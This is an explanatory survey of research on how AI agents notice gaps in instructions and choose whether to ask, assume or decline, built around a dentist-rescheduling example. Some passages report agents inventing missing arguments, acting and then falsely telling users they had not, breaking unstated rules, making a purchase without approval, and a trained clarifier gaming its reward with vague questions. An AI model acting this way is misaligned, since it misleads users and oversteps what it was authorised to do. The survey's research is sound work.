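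Research questions leave out different things. Deep-research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between one such agent and three junior researchers, who reworded a question whenever the answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording included information missing from the first. Of those 176 original questions, 45% left out the scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer, with some leaving out more than one. Three people in technical fields can't represent users in general, but they were at least asking their own questions.

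### The dentist request, gap by gap

| Open question | Possible readings | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which Jon? | Jon Reyes or John Reeves | earlier messages, or else the speaker |
| Which days are "next week"? | Monday to Friday, or the weekend too | the practice's free appointments |
| Does "after three" include 15:00? | from 15:00, or only later | the practice's free appointments |
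| Which opening? | Tuesday at 15:30 or Wednesday at 16:00 | the calendar if one clashes, or else the speaker |
| How should the agent tell Jon? | a call, an email or a text | the tools, which can only send texts |

Once the agent calls find_slots, it no longer needs to answer two of these questions. The practice has only two suitable openings, both on weekdays and both later than 15:00, so every reading of "next week" and "after three" leads to the same choice. An ambiguity matters only if its readings lead to different actions. If the practice also had a 15:00 opening on Monday, the agent would have to decide whether it counted. The speaker might be free from three o'clock, or might finish work at three and need half an hour to get there.

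"Jon" and "John" sound the same, so the spelling in the transcript doesn't settle who should get the message. Past messages might help the agent guess, though a guess based on habit is not the same as an instruction. If the last four texts about dental appointments went to Reyes, he is the likely recipient. But if the speaker wrote to Reeves this morning about a lift to Friday's appointment, that message is probably better evidence than the older four.

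The agent can rule out Tuesday if the calendar shows a meeting at 15:30. If both times are free, either satisfies the request as spoken, but the speaker may prefer one for a reason no tool can find, such as collecting a neighbour's child on Wednesdays.

"Let Jon know" also leaves the content of the message open. If Jon already knows about the appointment, "It's now Tuesday at half past three" is enough. Otherwise he won't know what "it" means, and the speaker may or may not want him to know it's the dentist.

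Wen and colleagues argue that agents should distinguish what they can find out by searching further from what only the user can tell them. For the dentist request, the agent can begin with list_events, find_slots and find_contact, since none of them changes anything. The user then has to specify which Jon and perhaps which day.

Sometimes the user doesn't know the missing detail either. If a researcher doesn't know a technical term, for example, the agent would do better to search first and offer a few possible terms to choose from than to ask for the term.

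### Why people leave things out

People speak this way because it usually works. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate. Among other things, they expect a speaker to be relevant and to give as much information as the purpose requires, but no more. In one example, a man beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The man assumes that the garage is open and sells petrol, though the passer-by said neither, because the answer would otherwise be pointless.

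A listener can fill gaps in the dentist request with similar reasoning. If the speaker had made it on Sunday 6 December, "next week" could have meant the week starting the next day. But Friday's appointment was already in that week, and few people would call a move within it a move "to next week", so a listener would choose the week after. The missing surname is also a clue, because the speaker would probably have added it if they thought there was any doubt about which Jon they meant.

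Shared experience lets people say even less. In "Referring as a Collaborative Process" (1986), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had one person describe abstract figures so that a partner, who couldn't see the speaker's set, could put them in the same order. Over six rounds with the same figures, the average description fell from 41 words to 8 as the pairs settled on short names, such as "the ice skater". A stranger who joined in the last round might not know which figure that meant, and an agent hearing about "Jon" for the first time is in much the same position.

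An agent may have more information about the speaker's calendar than a friend does, but it has no record of the speaker and Jon discussing the lift at breakfast. The speaker also can't easily tell what information the agent has. If a friend looks puzzled about which Jon is meant, the speaker can add a surname, but a phone gives no such sign unless the agent detects the gap and asks.

### Inventing the missing value

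Agents in 2024 often made up information that was missing from an instruction. To build the Noisy-ToolBench test, Wang and colleagues took clear requests from an existing test and added one of their four faults to each. They measured how often a model asked the question that would have resolved the fault. The table shows the results for two models that were prompted to reason step by step but not specifically told to ask questions. When no tool could fulfil a request, the right response was to say so.

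| Fault in the request | GPT-4o responded correctly | o3-mini responded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 52% | 0% |
| Several possible meanings | 18% | 0% |
| Wrong information | 12% | 0% |
| No suitable tool | 10% | 0% |

Although o3-mini never asked the right question, it made the correct calls for 16% of the requests with missing information. An invented value is sometimes right, so a developer who tries only a few requests may not notice that the agent is guessing.

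Wang and colleagues blame the fact that language models learn by predicting what text comes next. When a tool call has a field for a city, a model trained this way would naturally fill in a likely one. This explanation sounds plausible, but the test doesn't isolate the cause. The models tested are also old now, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

### Pairs of nearly identical tasks

A test made up only of faulty requests can't distinguish an agent that notices gaps from one that asks about everything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 263 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the user asks the agent to find the boarding-pass email for a booking and save the attached ticket. The first version gives the booking code, so the agent should carry out the request. The second omits the code, and the inbox holds several boarding passes, so the agent should stop. An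 agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

To pass the second version, the agent must refuse or ask a question. If the task would change something, such as a file or a booking, the agent must also leave it unchanged. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on the pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs the models got right in the five categories, out of eight, that are closest to the gaps in a spoken request.

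| Why the agent should stop | Example of the change | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suitable tool | the only tool for a required check is missing | 67 | 38–97 |
| Missing argument | the booking code is missing | 51 | 34–69 |
| Several possible actions | "save as a draft" becomes "finalize" | 39 | 19–53 |
| Contradictory request | a nonstop flight must have at least one stop | 33 | 15–69 |
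| Conflicting evidence | a location log gives two places for the same time | 28 | 15–40 |

The easiest gap to notice was a missing tool, which the agent can detect by reading the list of tools. The hardest was conflicting evidence, which includes false assumptions, such as when a user says a meeting is at two but the calendar has it at three. The agent has to compare a tool's result with something it has already read, because the result alone doesn't show the conflict.

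Across all eight categories, no model got more than 60% of the pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) were nearly tied but made different mistakes. Gemini handled 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back on 65.4% of the tasks it should not have done. Opus handled 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. Someone who mostly makes clear requests might prefer Gemini, while someone who tends to be vague might be safer with Opus.

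Newer models aren't necessarily better at finding what an instruction leaves open. GPT-5.5 handled more of the clear tasks than GPT-5 (87% against 74%) but held back correctly less often (61% against 70%). The second difference is uncertain, because each model attempted each task once and the margins of error overlap slightly. Models also held back about as often on tasks that would change something as on tasks that only asked for a report, though the first kind should call for more caution.

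In the three categories where the problem appears only during the work, a tool had returned the information the agent needed before it went wrong in 74% of the failures. That information may have been in the model's input without affecting its next step. In the dentist request, this would happen if find_contact returned both Jon Reyes and John Reeves and the agent texted the first.

Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the tasks where agents should have stopped, they acted and then told the user they hadn't, which is worse than a plain mistake because the user has no reason to check.

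The scores don't measure whether agents can identify what is missing and ask for it, because a flat refusal gets the same score as a good question. Some boundaries are also debatable. "Finalize" could mean save or send, but a user who has only ever asked the agent to save drafts might be annoyed to be asked. Three of the researchers checked 100 pairs and unanimously approved 89, with somewhat less agreement on ambiguous actions.

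### When the question still looks complete

A gap is harder to notice when the request makes sense without the missing detail. Wen and colleagues took detailed questions from three existing tests and removed scope limits, technical terms and stated preferences, separately and then together. They gave the original and edited questions to DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two fairly small agents trained for research, and to GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu. The agents' instructions included no warning that a question might be incomplete.

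A language model then sorted each run by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and answered on that basis, or answered without indicating that anything was missing. The table covers the questions with all three kinds of detail removed, and each range gives the lowest and highest percentage across the three tests.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of awareness |
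|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0 | 12.6–51.0 | 48.0–87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1 | 7.6–32.6 | 54.7–74.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–18.0 | 80.0–92.8 |

The three agents' answers scored 60–65% lower on one test and 26–53% lower on the other two when judged by what the original question had called for. Losing the scope or the technical terms generally did more harm than losing the preferences.

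The citations, however, were about as accurate as before. One question asked about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with inhaled tranexamic acid. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score halved. A reader who checked the references would find no problem with them and might not realise that the report was about a different kind of patient.

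The agents' searches used fewer words from the user's question and more words that appeared in neither the question nor any document the agents had found. Wen and colleagues suggest that these words came from the model's training. This resembles the older problem of agents inventing an argument for a tool call, but it is harder to spot because the invented detail is spread across a dozen searches instead of being in one field.

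"No sign of awareness" may be too harsh a label for some of these runs. A question about the drug and bleeding in general is reasonable, and an agent cannot know that the user was thinking of tonsils. Some missing details also don't matter. Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema did not hurt DR Tulu's answer, because it covered severe cases anyway.

Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of the four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs where the agent showed no sign of noticing the gap. This is probably because agents noticed the gap mainly when it was large, so the runs with stated assumptions were harder to begin with. Stating an assumption still lets the user correct it.

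### Rules that nobody mentioned

People also leave out restrictions, and an agent can finish the job without finding out about them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AM-Bench* with 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder. They made the goal, context or constraints of each task ambiguous or absent, then ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model information and runs its tool calls). The table compares the results with those for the complete instructions.

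| What was unclear or missing | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Goal, such as which result to produce | completion fell by 57.2 percentage points |
| Context, such as which data source to use | agents processed about 66,600 more tokens (short pieces of text) per run, with no gain in success |
| Constraints, such as which files are off limits | completion fell by 2.1 points, and compliance with the constraints by 73.0 |

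Agents completed fewer tasks when the goal was unclear, partly because some rightly stopped to ask a question and nobody answered. When the constraints were unclear, agents nearly always carried on and did what the user had asked, but broke a rule in the process. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have let them finish much of the uncompleted work but prevented few of the violations, presumably because agents seldom asked about constraints.

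Blaming the agents for all of this would be unfair, because some versions of the request left out a rule that the scoring still enforced. But when an agent opens a user's private files, the user is no better off if the agent didn't know the rule.

The dentist request has a rule of this kind, which is to leave Thursday's appointment alone. The speaker never said so because any person would take it for granted. An agent that cancelled Thursday's appointment as a duplicate could still truthfully report that it had moved Friday's appointment to Tuesday.

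## Deciding whether to ask, assume or decline

An agent that notices a gap in an instruction can ask the speaker about it, choose the likeliest reading and carry on, or decline to act. Asking is worthwhile when the expected loss that the answer would avoid is greater than the cost of the question. If the answer is certain to settle the matter, the agent should ask when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

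The penalties can be in any unit, because only their ratios matter. Suppose that, for the dentist request, the penalty is 1 for asking a question, 10 for messaging the wrong person, and 2 for booking an appointment on the less convenient day.

| What is open | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of the mistake | Expected loss from guessing | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which Jon, if Reyes is 80% likely | 20% | 10 | 2 | ask |
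| Which Jon, if Reyes is 95% likely | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | write to Reyes |
| Tuesday or Wednesday | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | choose one and say so |

Given these figures, the agent should ask about Jon whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. It has no reason to ask about the day, because with two openings the more likely one is wrong at most half the time. It should still say "I've taken Tuesday at half past three, but Wednesday at four was free too", so that the speaker can switch while the other opening is available. Admitting a guess afterwards helps less with a message, because the wrong person may already have read it.

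An answer doesn't always settle the matter. If the agent asks "Jon Reyes or John Reeves?" in a noisy kitchen, it could mishear the reply. If the reply settled the matter only 40% of the time, asking would reduce the expected loss of 2 by 0.8, which is less than the loss from asking the question.

A second question may have a smaller penalty than the first. Once the agent has interrupted the speaker to ask about Jon, adding "and is Tuesday or Wednesday better?" might carry a penalty of only 0.4, less than the 0.6 it would save. But two answers in one reply are harder to catch.

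### Informative answers that change nothing

An agent can learn a lot about the user from the answer to a question without getting any better at deciding what to do next. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers can't help it choose, but asking when they need to arrive can.

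They also illustrate this with a small game in which a player guesses the result of a coin toss. Before guessing, the player can learn either the result or an unrelated random number. If there are eight possible numbers, the number carries three bits of information and the toss only one. But learning the number leaves the player with a 50% chance of winning, while learning the result makes winning certain.

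The value of a question also depends on how the recipient uses the answer. A player who always guesses heads gains nothing from learning the result of the toss. Likewise, asking which Jon the user means is a waste of time if the agent hears "Reyes" and then passes the identifier for Reeves to send_message.

### Where the probabilities come from

The agent could get the 80% for Reyes from past texts if four of the last five about appointments went to him, though five texts are weak evidence. The developer could also have the model choose a contact several times and use the share of runs that pick Reyes as the estimate. But runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so they may agree on the wrong person.

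The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. But the model generates its answer like any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that choices it marks "95%" are right 95% of the time. A model whose stated confidence matches its success rate is called calibrated.

Suppose messaging the wrong contact carries a penalty of 10 and asking the user carries a penalty of 1. A model assigns 95% confidence to every contact it picks but is right only 80% of the time. At 95% confidence, the expected penalty for guessing is 0.5, so the model never asks. Over 100 messages, it makes about 20 mistakes, for a total penalty of about 200, whereas asking every time would have led to a total of 100.

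Huang and colleagues tested a method in which a model estimates its chance of success if it asks first and if it acts at once. The model asks when the difference passes a threshold, which the researchers tuned on other tasks. This method raised the model's score on travel planning from 26.7% to 49.2%, but lowered its score in a game of twenty questions from 49.1% to 39.0%. Poor estimates may have caused the drop, but the test doesn't isolate the cause.

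A developer can check a model's confidence estimates by logging each one and recording whether the user later corrected the choice. If choices the model rated 95% likely to be right are right only 80% of the time, the developer can adjust the threshold for asking. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help when the agent hasn't noticed the ambiguity, such as when "Jon" could refer to two people.

### Rewarding questions that help

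Researchers have trained models to ask when a question is likely to be worthwhile, instead of having an agent calculate these losses each time. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, September 2026) describes one such method, CIGAsk. The model answers questions about tables and passages, and can first ask a simulated user up to three questions.

In one example, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user more or less repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant. The user answered 2019, and the model gave the correct figure.

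CIGAsk rewards a question by how much the reply raises the likelihood of the right answer:

gain = log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

A fixed copy of the model calculates both likelihoods, once with the reply in the conversation and once without it. If the reply raises the likelihood from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. Training multiplies this gain by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.42. If the question is vague and the reply only repeats the original request, the reward is close to zero.

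The copy that grades the model's questions has to stay fixed, because otherwise the model would be grading its own questions as it changed. When Li and colleagues used the current model to grade them instead, final accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

This reward teaches a model what to ask but does not encourage it to ask. A separate reward trains it to decide whether to ask, using labels in the training data that mark each request as ambiguous or clear.

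| Request | Model asked | Model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The zero matters because most requests in the data are clear. If a model also earned 0.3 for not asking about a clear request, one that never asked anything would outscore models that did.

The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents. The score in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one. Every row uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

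| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt the model to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Train on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the gain reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the ask-or-not reward | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |

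A model that decided for itself when to ask did so more often for clear requests than for ambiguous ones, so telling an agent to ask when unsure may not achieve much. The two rewards account for only part of CIGAsk's improvement, because training on the accuracy of the final answer alone raised the score to 0.683. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

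CIGAsk asks about 26% of clear requests, and most requests are clear. Only about 16% of those in PACIFIC are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, CIGAsk would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. A version built on Google's Gemma 2 9B did much better, asking about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. Users would probably prefer that version, although its answer score was slightly lower, at 0.774.

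### The same idea in an agent with tools

In June, Deng, Li and colleagues applied a similar reward to agents that use tools (*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, 2026). They left the agent unchanged and trained a small separate model, the clarifier, to watch it. After each tool call, the clarifier either asks the user a question or stays silent.

The reward for a question is how much the question and its reply raise the average log-likelihood of the user's whole goal. Not asking earns zero, so a question that only adds clutter and lowers the average scores worse than not asking. For example, a customer wanted to exchange some trainers and pay with a gift card. Asking her to confirm the exchange again moved the average from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking how she wanted to pay got her to give the card number and moved the average to −2.62, for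 a reward of 0.65.

The clarifier's own model calculates these likelihoods as it trains, which CIGAsk's results suggest is risky. But here the reward rose steadily during training, with no sign of collapse.

The researchers tested the clarifier on τ-Bench, in which agents handle retail and airline requests from simulated customers. Average success across five agents rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to a reported 27.3% with it, and tasks took 0.3 more steps on average. A larger, untrained clarifier asked about twice as many questions and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%.

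The reported gain of 3.7 points is slightly too high. The separate results for the five agents average 27.0%, not 27.3%. The average also gives the 50 airline tasks the same weight as the 115 retail tasks, and the agents improved by 5.4 points on airline tasks but only 1.4 on retail. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 2.6 points.

Deng and colleagues also tested one of the agents with a customer who explained everything at the start. This raised its success rate only from 15.4% to 18.0%, and using the trained clarifier instead raised it to 17.8%. The clarifier therefore provided nearly all of the improvement that agent could get from extra information. Most of its failures had causes other than missing information, so better questions could not have prevented them.

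### Comparing a question with no question

Both methods reward information, so a model can earn the reward with a question that doesn't affect the outcome. CLEAT, published in October, directly measures how a question affects the outcome. During training, the agent continues from the same point in a conversation several times, always with the same hidden goal. It usually makes two runs without an added question, two after the question that looks most promising, and one after a different question.

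value of a question = average result after asking − average result without asking

Suppose an agent texts the right Jon in one of the two runs without an added question, and in both runs after asking "Jon Reyes or John Reeves?" If a correct text scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the question is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the agent instead asks why the speaker is moving the appointment and still succeeds only half the time, that question is worth 0. The agent can still ask its own questions in the runs without an added one, so CLEAT gives no credit for a question the agent would have asked anyway.

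A small network learns to predict these values from the conversation so far. When the agent is in use, the network asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. The network and the agent train together because a question's value rises as the agent gets better at using answers and falls as it learns to manage without them. When the researchers stopped updating the network during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

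On IN3, a test that mixes vague instructions with complete ones, Qwen3 4B without additional training correctly judged whether to ask 65.74% of the time. Training on demonstrations, the best rival method, raised this to 77.47%, and CLEAT raised it to 83.95%. With CLEAT, the model asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. It recovered 67.58% of the missing details, weighted by importance, compared with 54.26% without the training. So an agent can correctly decide to ask and still not find out everything it needs.

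CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tried. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the best rival. But on telephone-company requests the scores were 24.9% and 24.2%, a smaller difference than the variation between runs.

The same study gives some evidence that predicted value is a better guide than information gain for choosing questions. When the researchers used information gain to choose which questions the agent practised, scores were lower in all six settings. On airline requests, the agent scored 23.3% with information gain, 26.7% with no guidance and 35.0% with CLEAT's predicted values. The researchers suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task itself.

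They also trained the same model with Deng and colleagues' reward, which raised its score on travel planning from 26.7% to 43.8% but lowered its score on retail requests from 20.9% to 18.0%. Researchers may not get the best results from a rival's method, so this comparison is weaker than one by an independent group.

CLEAT can subtract a penalty for each question, but the penalty is zero unless a test sets one. With no penalty, the agent asks whenever it predicts even a slight gain. That is reasonable in a simulation, but a developer would have to set a penalty that accounts for the user's time before using CLEAT with people.

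### Which facts matter, and which ones users have

An instruction may have too many gaps for an agent to ask about them all. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem in software repair, where automated tests can check whether a repair works. They had GPT-5 rewrite each of 500 reports of real software problems in three ways, leaving out different kinds of information. A coding agent succeeded on 23.7% of a sample of 700 rewritten reports, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

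They estimated how much each kind of information mattered using Shapley values, the method of dividing a joint payoff that Chiba and colleagues applied to transcripts. They then trained a model called CLARITI to ask about the kinds that mattered most. The shares in the second column of the table add up to 1. The last two columns show how GPT-5 and CLARITI divided their questions among the six kinds, though some questions fit none of them.

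| Missing information | Share of importance | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong, such as an error message | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to build the repair | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps that reproduce the fault | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
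| Outside documents | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The order is only a rough guide, because the margins of error overlap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information people omit most often isn't the most important, but their figures conflict. Their table shows error information missing from 65% of vague reports and expected behaviour from 33%, while their discussion swaps the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most often omitted and the most important.

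Even a question about something important is useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the answer was missing from the shortened report but present in the full one. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see, copy or do. Most users can paste an error message or say which version of Python they have, but few could say in what order a program's internal components run.

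CLARITI's training rewards questions that the user could answer, that concern an important kind of information, and that don't repeat the report or follow a stock template. In a test on 250 shortened reports, a simulated user answered CLARITI's questions from the full version of each report, and the same coding agent then attempted the repair.

| Questions from | Repairs that worked | Questions per report |
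|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI made only three more repairs than GPT-5, so the two performed about equally well. The more useful result is that CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. For one report, GPT-5 Nano asked only for information the report already contained, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked nothing.

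Even so, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, almost the same share as GPT-5's. Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell by 12 points to 24.4%. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its input. They may be right, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, which seems too small a change to explain the whole drop. An earlier stage of CLARITI's training produced a slightly higher share of answerable questions, 38.2%, but a success rate of only 24.2%.

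### What asking costs people

Asking makes the most sense when a mistake would be serious and the speaker has the answer ready. The software study shows how much a few questions can recover, and a person can say "Reyes" in a second. But the question interrupts someone who may be driving, and the agent has to wait for the reply, interpret it and respond. If the person has already left the room, nothing happens until they come back.

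If an agent asked unnecessary questions as often as the Qwen version of CIGAsk, someone who makes 20 clear requests a day would get about five of them. That person might start answering without listening, or stop using the agent.

Asking more questions doesn't always improve the result. Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions an agent could ask. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. The researchers think the extra exchanges distract the agent.

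All four studies used simulated users who had the full goal or the missing details and replied whenever the agent asked. Training with such users can teach an agent bad habits. Deng and colleagues found that their usual simulated customer answered "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of the goal, so the clarifier learned to earn high rewards by repeating vague questions like this. The researchers fixed the problem by training with a stricter customer, who answered "No, that's all", but returned to the more helpful one for the main tests.

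An unreliable simulated user causes the opposite problem. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in that role with a small model that gave the intended reply in only one of eight cases they checked by hand. CIGAsk then asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. A real person who mishears the question could mislead an agent in a similar way.

None of these studies measured how much of a real person's time or patience a question uses up. Until someone does, the value of 1 assigned to asking a question in the dentist example is a guess. The right threshold probably differs between a driver and someone sitting at a desk.

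### When to decline

An agent should decline when no answer to a clarifying question would make an acceptable action possible. If the speaker says "Phone the practice about parking" and the agent has no tool for making calls, asking which number to ring only wastes time. The agent should say that it can't phone and offer something it can do.

Sometimes the agent needs to ask a question or look something up before it can tell whether to carry out a request. In one of Deng and colleagues' tests, an airline customer reported that travel insurance was "already added but not showing". That could have meant a display fault or a missing policy. After the clarifier asked a question, the agent checked the booking and found no insurance. The airline didn't allow customers to add it after booking, so the agent passed the case to a human instead of trying to change the reservation.

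When an instruction rests on a false assumption, the agent should usually correct it rather than refuse. If the speaker says "Move my Wednesday dentist" but the appointments are on Thursday and Friday, the agent can say so and ask which one to move. Flatly refusing would be safe but unhelpful, since the speaker can fix the problem with a one-word answer.

The timing of a question also matters. In another airline case, a customer wanted a better cabin for "up to $600", which could have meant the price of the upgrade or of the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked which the customer meant. The cost was within the budget, but the question came too late to have prevented a mistake. The customer also hadn't approved the purchase, and an agent may need approval even when the request is clear.

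If the speaker doesn't answer, the agent should weigh guessing against waiting. Suppose telling Jon an hour late does 1.5 units of harm. If the speaker is 80% likely to mean Reyes, guessing does 2 units of harm on average, so the agent should wait. It can still move the appointment, because that doesn't depend on which Jon the speaker meant, and then say: "Your Friday dentist appointment is now on Tuesday at half past three. I haven't told Jon yet, because I don't know whether you mean Jon Reyes or John Reeves."

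## Turning the request into a plan and tool calls

Once the speaker confirms that they mean Jon Reyes, the agent has everything it needs from them, but the calendar won't change until the model writes tool calls that software can run. The order of these calls matters because some need values that only an earlier call can supply.

### How a tool call works

The agent's software puts the request and the schemas of the available tools into the model's context, the text the model works from. A simplified schema for move_event might look like this:

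```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "description": "Moves a calendar entry and its booking at the practice.",
  "parameters": {
    "event": {"type": "string"},
    "new_start": {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"}
  },
  "required": ["event", "new_start"]
}
```

According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the developer's application usually runs the tool calls the model writes, but Anthropic runs some tools itself, such as web search.

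The application should first check the call against the schema. If an argument is missing or has the wrong type, the application sends the model an error message. Otherwise, it runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then processes the whole context again and writes either another call or a reply to the user.

Because of this rereading, an agent reads far more than it writes. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) ran Claude Haiku 5.5 through 800 simulated conversations about tasks such as managing files and booking travel. The model read about 68 tokens for every one it wrote, although a cache made most of that reading cheap.

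The descriptions in a schema often leave out what a call will do to the outside world. None of the 128 function descriptions in that test included a warning that a call would delete, send or pay for something. Kovalenko and Redchych added labels marking which functions only read data and which could do lasting harm, but the labels made no measurable difference to any of the eight models they tried. They didn't tell the models to use the labels, so an explicit instruction might work better.

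### Valid structure, wrong values

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In constrained decoding, software works out which tokens could continue a valid call, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and chooses from those that remain. After `"new_start": "2026-12-`, for example, the next character has to be a digit from 0 to 3, so the model can't write "Tuesday". If the model finishes the call, the result will be valid JSON (a common text format for structured data) with a real function name and arguments of the right type.

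The filter, like the schema, can't catch a correctly formatted time on the wrong day. *ToolMATH* (2026) counts calls that break the schema separately from calls with the right types but wrong values. Constrained decoding prevents only the first kind of error.

A developer can tighten the filter as the task goes on. After list_events returns the two dentist appointments, the software could allow only their identifiers in move_event. The model could then no longer invent an identifier, but it could still choose the one for Thursday.

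The filter can also lead the model to guess. If the model starts a call to move_event before it has a new time, it has to make one up to finish the call, because the schema requires one. The model therefore needs the option of writing a question instead of a call.

Anthropic's *Advanced tool use* points out that a tool's schema can't express when to include an optional argument or which combinations of arguments make sense. It recommends giving the model examples of correct calls.

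Strong models now rarely make format errors, even without constrained decoding. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.0 format errors per task at all four levels of difficulty. But at the hardest level, they left out a required argument between 0.3 and 1.1 times per task. Constrained decoding would have made them supply those arguments, though not necessarily with the right values.

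### The dentist request as five calls

The `needs` field below lists the earlier calls whose results each call depends on, and it isn't part of a normal tool call. "FROM" marks a value the agent doesn't have at the start.

```json
{"id": 1, "name": "list_events", "needs": [],
 "arguments": {"from": "2026-12-07", "to": "2026-12-13"}}

{"id": 2, "name": "find_slots", "needs": [1],
 "arguments": {"practice": "FROM 1", "from": "2026-12-14",
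               "to": "2026-12-18", "earliest": "15:00"}}

{"id": 3, "name": "move_event", "needs": [1, 2],
 "arguments": {"event": "FROM 1", "new_start": "FROM 2"}}

{"id": 4, "name": "find_contact", "needs": [],
 "arguments": {"name": "Jon"}}

{"id": 5, "name": "send_message", "needs": [3, 4],
 "arguments": {"contact": "FROM 4", "text": "Dentist now FROM 3"}}
```

The agent should wait for move_event to succeed before writing the message, even though find_slots has already returned a time. Otherwise, Jon might get a time that the practice never booked. The contact lookup doesn't depend on any other call, so it can happen at any point before the message, even alongside the first call. If the agent makes one call at a time, four different orders are correct, and a test that accepted only the order above would reject the other three, which are also correct.

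The agent can choose each call after reading the previous result, plan all the calls in advance, or write a program that makes the calls. The difference is easiest to see when something changes midway. For example, another patient might take the Tuesday opening just after find_slots returns it, so the attempt to move the appointment there fails.

### One step at a time

In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation. A thought is text that changes nothing outside the model's context, such as "The Friday entry is the one to move." The action is a tool call, and the observation is its result. When the Tuesday slot disappears, the error becomes the next observation. The agent hasn't yet written the message to Jon, so it can try Wednesday at 16:00 and give him that time.

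Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with reasoning alone, using Google's PaLM model. ReAct did better at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but slightly worse on questions that required combining several Wikipedia passages (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of wrong answers to those questions, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% with reasoning alone, partly because the model sometimes repeated the same thoughts and actions.

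*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success mainly to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the tasks, so the model's thoughts may not have been what made it work. Even so, coding agents typically use the same loop of action and observation, according to *StateMirror* (2026).

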